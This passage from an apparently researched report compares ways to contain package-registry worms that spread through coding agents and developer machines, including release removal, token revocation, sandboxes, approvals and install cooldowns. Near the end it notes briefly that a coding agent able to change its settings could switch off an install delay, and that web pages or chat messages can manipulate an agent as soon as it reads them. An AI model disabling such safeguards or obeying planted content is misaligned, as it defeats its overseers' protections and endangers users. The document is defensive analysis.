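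Disconnecting as a precaution caused some of the disruption. According to the National Audit Office, 46 trusts counted as uninfected still reported disruption, and some had shut down email and other systems because they had received no central advice in time. As in 1988, the shutdowns made it harder to coordinate the response, and staff used telephones and WhatsApp instead.

An off switch of this kind is a matter of luck, as was the faulty check that exposed the Morris worm. A registry or the maker of a coding agent can create a similar off switch deliberately by keeping the ability to withdraw a release or disable a plugin everywhere.

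### Which measures suit coding agents

The table compares the main containment measures for developers' machines and agents, using evidence from the npm worms, the Cline release and the AgentWorm experiment.

| Measure | Effect in the model | Evidence | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing releases from the registry | Lowers transmission | npm had a clean default version of keyv after about 100 minutes | Copies remain in lockfiles and caches, and infected machines stay infected |
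| Revoking stolen credentials | Speeds removal | Over 60% of leaked npm tokens still worked after about a week | Interrupts releases; Cline deleted the wrong token |
| Sandbox on by default | Shrinks the susceptible population | No AgentWorm infection outlasted the session | Discards changes the user may want to keep |
| Approval before each release | Lowers transmission | ChainDrop's code tested whether tokens could publish without a second login | A person has to be available for every release |
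| Approval before each command | Lowers transmission | Little direct evidence | One user spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on it |

Removing poisoned releases one by one resembles blocking by address. Each newly compromised account publishes more releases, which npm has to find before they compromise the next account. ChainDrop's first release from another publisher came after three minutes, too soon for anyone to have confirmed a detection. Blocking uploads that contain known malicious code, as GitHub did in September 2025, resembles filtering by content. One rule covers every account until the attacker changes the code.

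Revoking a victim's credentials stops the malware from using them to infect others, even if it is still on the machine. The tokens leaked in 2025 lasted so long because their owners had to revoke them, and Conficker's victims show how slow people can be to act. Automatic expiry doesn't depend on owners. NuGet, the package registry for Microsoft's .NET, has cut the maximum life of its publishing keys from 365 days to 30, according to *Package manager trends* (2026). Like npm's seven-day limit, this helps mainly against an attacker who saves stolen keys for later.

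The sandbox has the strongest experimental result, but few OpenClaw users seem to have turned it on. Defaults also seem to have mattered with Conficker. Other things being equal, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user at the peak as countries with low rates. Asghari and colleagues think this is partly because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. A correlation between countries can't prove that, but it supports turning protection on by default, with exceptions for agents that need real credentials or have to make lasting changes.

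Human approval makes more sense for package releases than for an agent's commands. An agent may run hundreds of commands a day, nearly all harmless, so its user has good reason to stop reading the approval requests. Most maintainers publish far less often, and one release can reach thousands of machines. In systems such as Debian and Homebrew, someone other than the author already reviews a new version before users can install it. On npm, a release is available worldwide within seconds unless its maintainers have chosen staged publishing.

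### Waiting before installing a new version

Another way to allow time for review is to refuse any package version less than, say, a week old. A machine that waits avoids a poisoned release if the registry removes it before the wait ends. The bad version of Cline was the newest for about eight hours, so any wait longer than that would have avoided it.

William Woodruff, a software security engineer, examined ten attacks through shared packages and found that the malicious version was available for less than a week in eight of them. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites this count in a survey of tools that support waiting periods. Likhith claims that people detect most such attacks within 24 hours. StepSecurity has an interest in that figure because it sells a check that enforces a wait, but Woodruff's count also suggests that most attacks are caught quickly.

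A worm can die out even if some machines install new releases immediately. In the earlier illustration based on Cline's downloads, R was 4 if the release stayed up for eight hours. If a share q of the machines waits longer than that before installing it, R falls to 4(1 − q), which is below 1 when more than three quarters of them wait. Unlike Williamson's throttle, waiting also protects the machine that does it, so its owner has a reason to adopt the delay before others do.

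Support for waiting periods has spread quickly since September 2025.

| Tool | Used for | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | JavaScript packages | Available since September 2025, one day by default from version 11 |
| Yarn, Bun | JavaScript packages | Available since September and October 2025 |
| npm | JavaScript packages | Available since February 2026 |
| uv, pip, Poetry | Python packages | Available |
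| Bundler | Ruby packages | Available since June 2026 |
| Cargo | Rust packages | Experimental since August 2026 |
| Go, Composer, Dart | Go, PHP and Dart packages | Under discussion |
| Dependabot | Proposing updates | Three days by default |
| Snyk | Proposing updates | 21 days, which users can't change |
| VS Code | Updating add-ons | Two hours by default |

pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* justifies the one-day default on the grounds that malware is usually detected quickly. Users can switch it off. The settings have at least fourteen different names across these tools, which makes it easy to get one wrong. In a compromise of the Nx package, an old version of pnpm ignored a waiting period that the user had set. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error when they don't recognise a setting.

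A coding agent that installs packages through one of these tools gets the same delay as its user. But an agent with permission to change the settings could turn the delay off, so it is safer to enforce it somewhere the agent can't reach. The Ruby package server gem.coop has been testing this with a list that holds back new releases for 48 hours. Anyone who installs from that list gets the delay without configuring anything.

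The agents' own updates have less protection. VS Code's two-hour delay would be too short for an incident like Cline's. It also doesn't apply to new installations, manual updates or add-ons from trusted publishers, including OpenAI.

Waiting before installing a new package version gives automated scanners, including npm's own, time to check it first. This can help even if everyone waits, because scanners can detect a bad version without relying on reports from victims. In the Cline case, StepSecurity's monitor flagged the release in 14 minutes without any such reports.

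The objection is stronger for code that looks harmless on inspection. Socket, the company that found SANDWORM_MODE, reports that critics call waiting periods "security theater" because a sophisticated attacker can stay quiet until the wait is over. If researchers can discover an attack only from what it does on victims' machines, having everyone wait just postpones discovery. Two of Woodruff's ten attacks also lasted a week or more.

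Waiting is risky when the new version fixes a security flaw. The Witty worm appeared one day after the corrected software was released, so every customer who waited a week would have been exposed. Dependabot, Renovate (a similar tool) and Hex, the package manager for Elixir, therefore lift the delay when someone publishes a security warning about the version in use. This works only if the warning is published promptly.

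Some attacks would get past a delay of any practical length. codewhisperer.dev's *Package maturity gates* lists packages with misleading names, malicious maintainers, and bad code that nobody notices for months. A delay also doesn't stop attacks through projects opened straight from GitHub, the route that Miasma and testmetest used, or through a web page or chat message that manipulates an agent as soon as it reads it.
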